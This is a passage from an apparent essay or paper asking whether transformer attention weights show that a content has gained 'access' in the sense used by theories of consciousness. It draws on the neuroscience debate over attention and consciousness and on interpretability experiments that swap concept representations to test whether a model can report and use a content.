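So attention can carry accessible content, but the experiment doesn't show that a softmax contest decides which content becomes accessible, because removing a head deletes everything it would have passed on, whatever its weights were. A broadcast head is also defined by what it could transmit, and at a given moment it may have most of its weight on a sink. We need both its weights and the contents of the positions it reads to learn what it is broadcasting.

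### Attention without consciousness in people

People show a similar gap between attention and access. In *Attention and consciousness: two distinct brain processes*, Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya (2007) argued that attention and consciousness can each occur without the other. As an example of attention without consciousness, they could point to a patient with blindsight who responded faster to a target in his blind field when a cue indicated where it would appear, although he reported no experience of seeing the target.

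As evidence of consciousness without attention, they cited experiments in which people could tell whether a scene briefly shown off to the side contained an animal, even while a difficult task at the center of their gaze occupied their attention.

Cohen, Cavanagh and colleagues (2012) replied in *The attentional requirements of consciousness* that the second kind of evidence fails. They argued that the central tasks left some attention free, and that people miss even the gist of a scene when the competing task is demanding enough. They concluded that attention is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

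*A systematic approach to answering the easy problems of consciousness* (2026) observes that most theories that discuss attention treat it as a mechanism separate from consciousness. Subliminal stimuli fit this view, since attention alone doesn't bring them into the workspace.

Both sides of the dispute accept that attention can occur without consciousness. So even if a transformer's attention head did what neuroscientists mean by attention, a large weight would not show that the content had gained access.

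### What evidence of access would need

Evidence of access has to come from what a model can do with a content. The most direct test is whether the model can report the content when asked about it. But a model may be able to report a content and do nothing else with it, so we also need to test whether it can use the content flexibly.

Gurnee and colleagues did this by making the same replacement in prompts that call for different operations. They swapped the J-lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" and asked for the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space. The swap worked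 least well for numbers, so the model may compute with them elsewhere or represent them in a way the lens doesn't detect.

The third requirement is intervention, because a content can be readable in a model that isn't using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whatever the task was. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, a difference between tasks that the readout alone would not have revealed.

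Huang and Wang make the same distinction for models that process images. Such a model can answer a question wrongly even when the information it needs can be read from its internal representations. They therefore changed the representations of concepts and found that this could redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning.

These tests can establish access without reference to attention weights. To find out whether a particular softmax contest gave a content access, we could combine them with He and Wu's method. We would change the weights in one head at one position so that the head read "road" instead of "chicken", leave everything else alone, and then ask the model several different questions about what "it" refers to. If all the answers switched to the road, that contest would have determined which content became available, but if only the next word changed, it would have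 determined only what that head read at that position.
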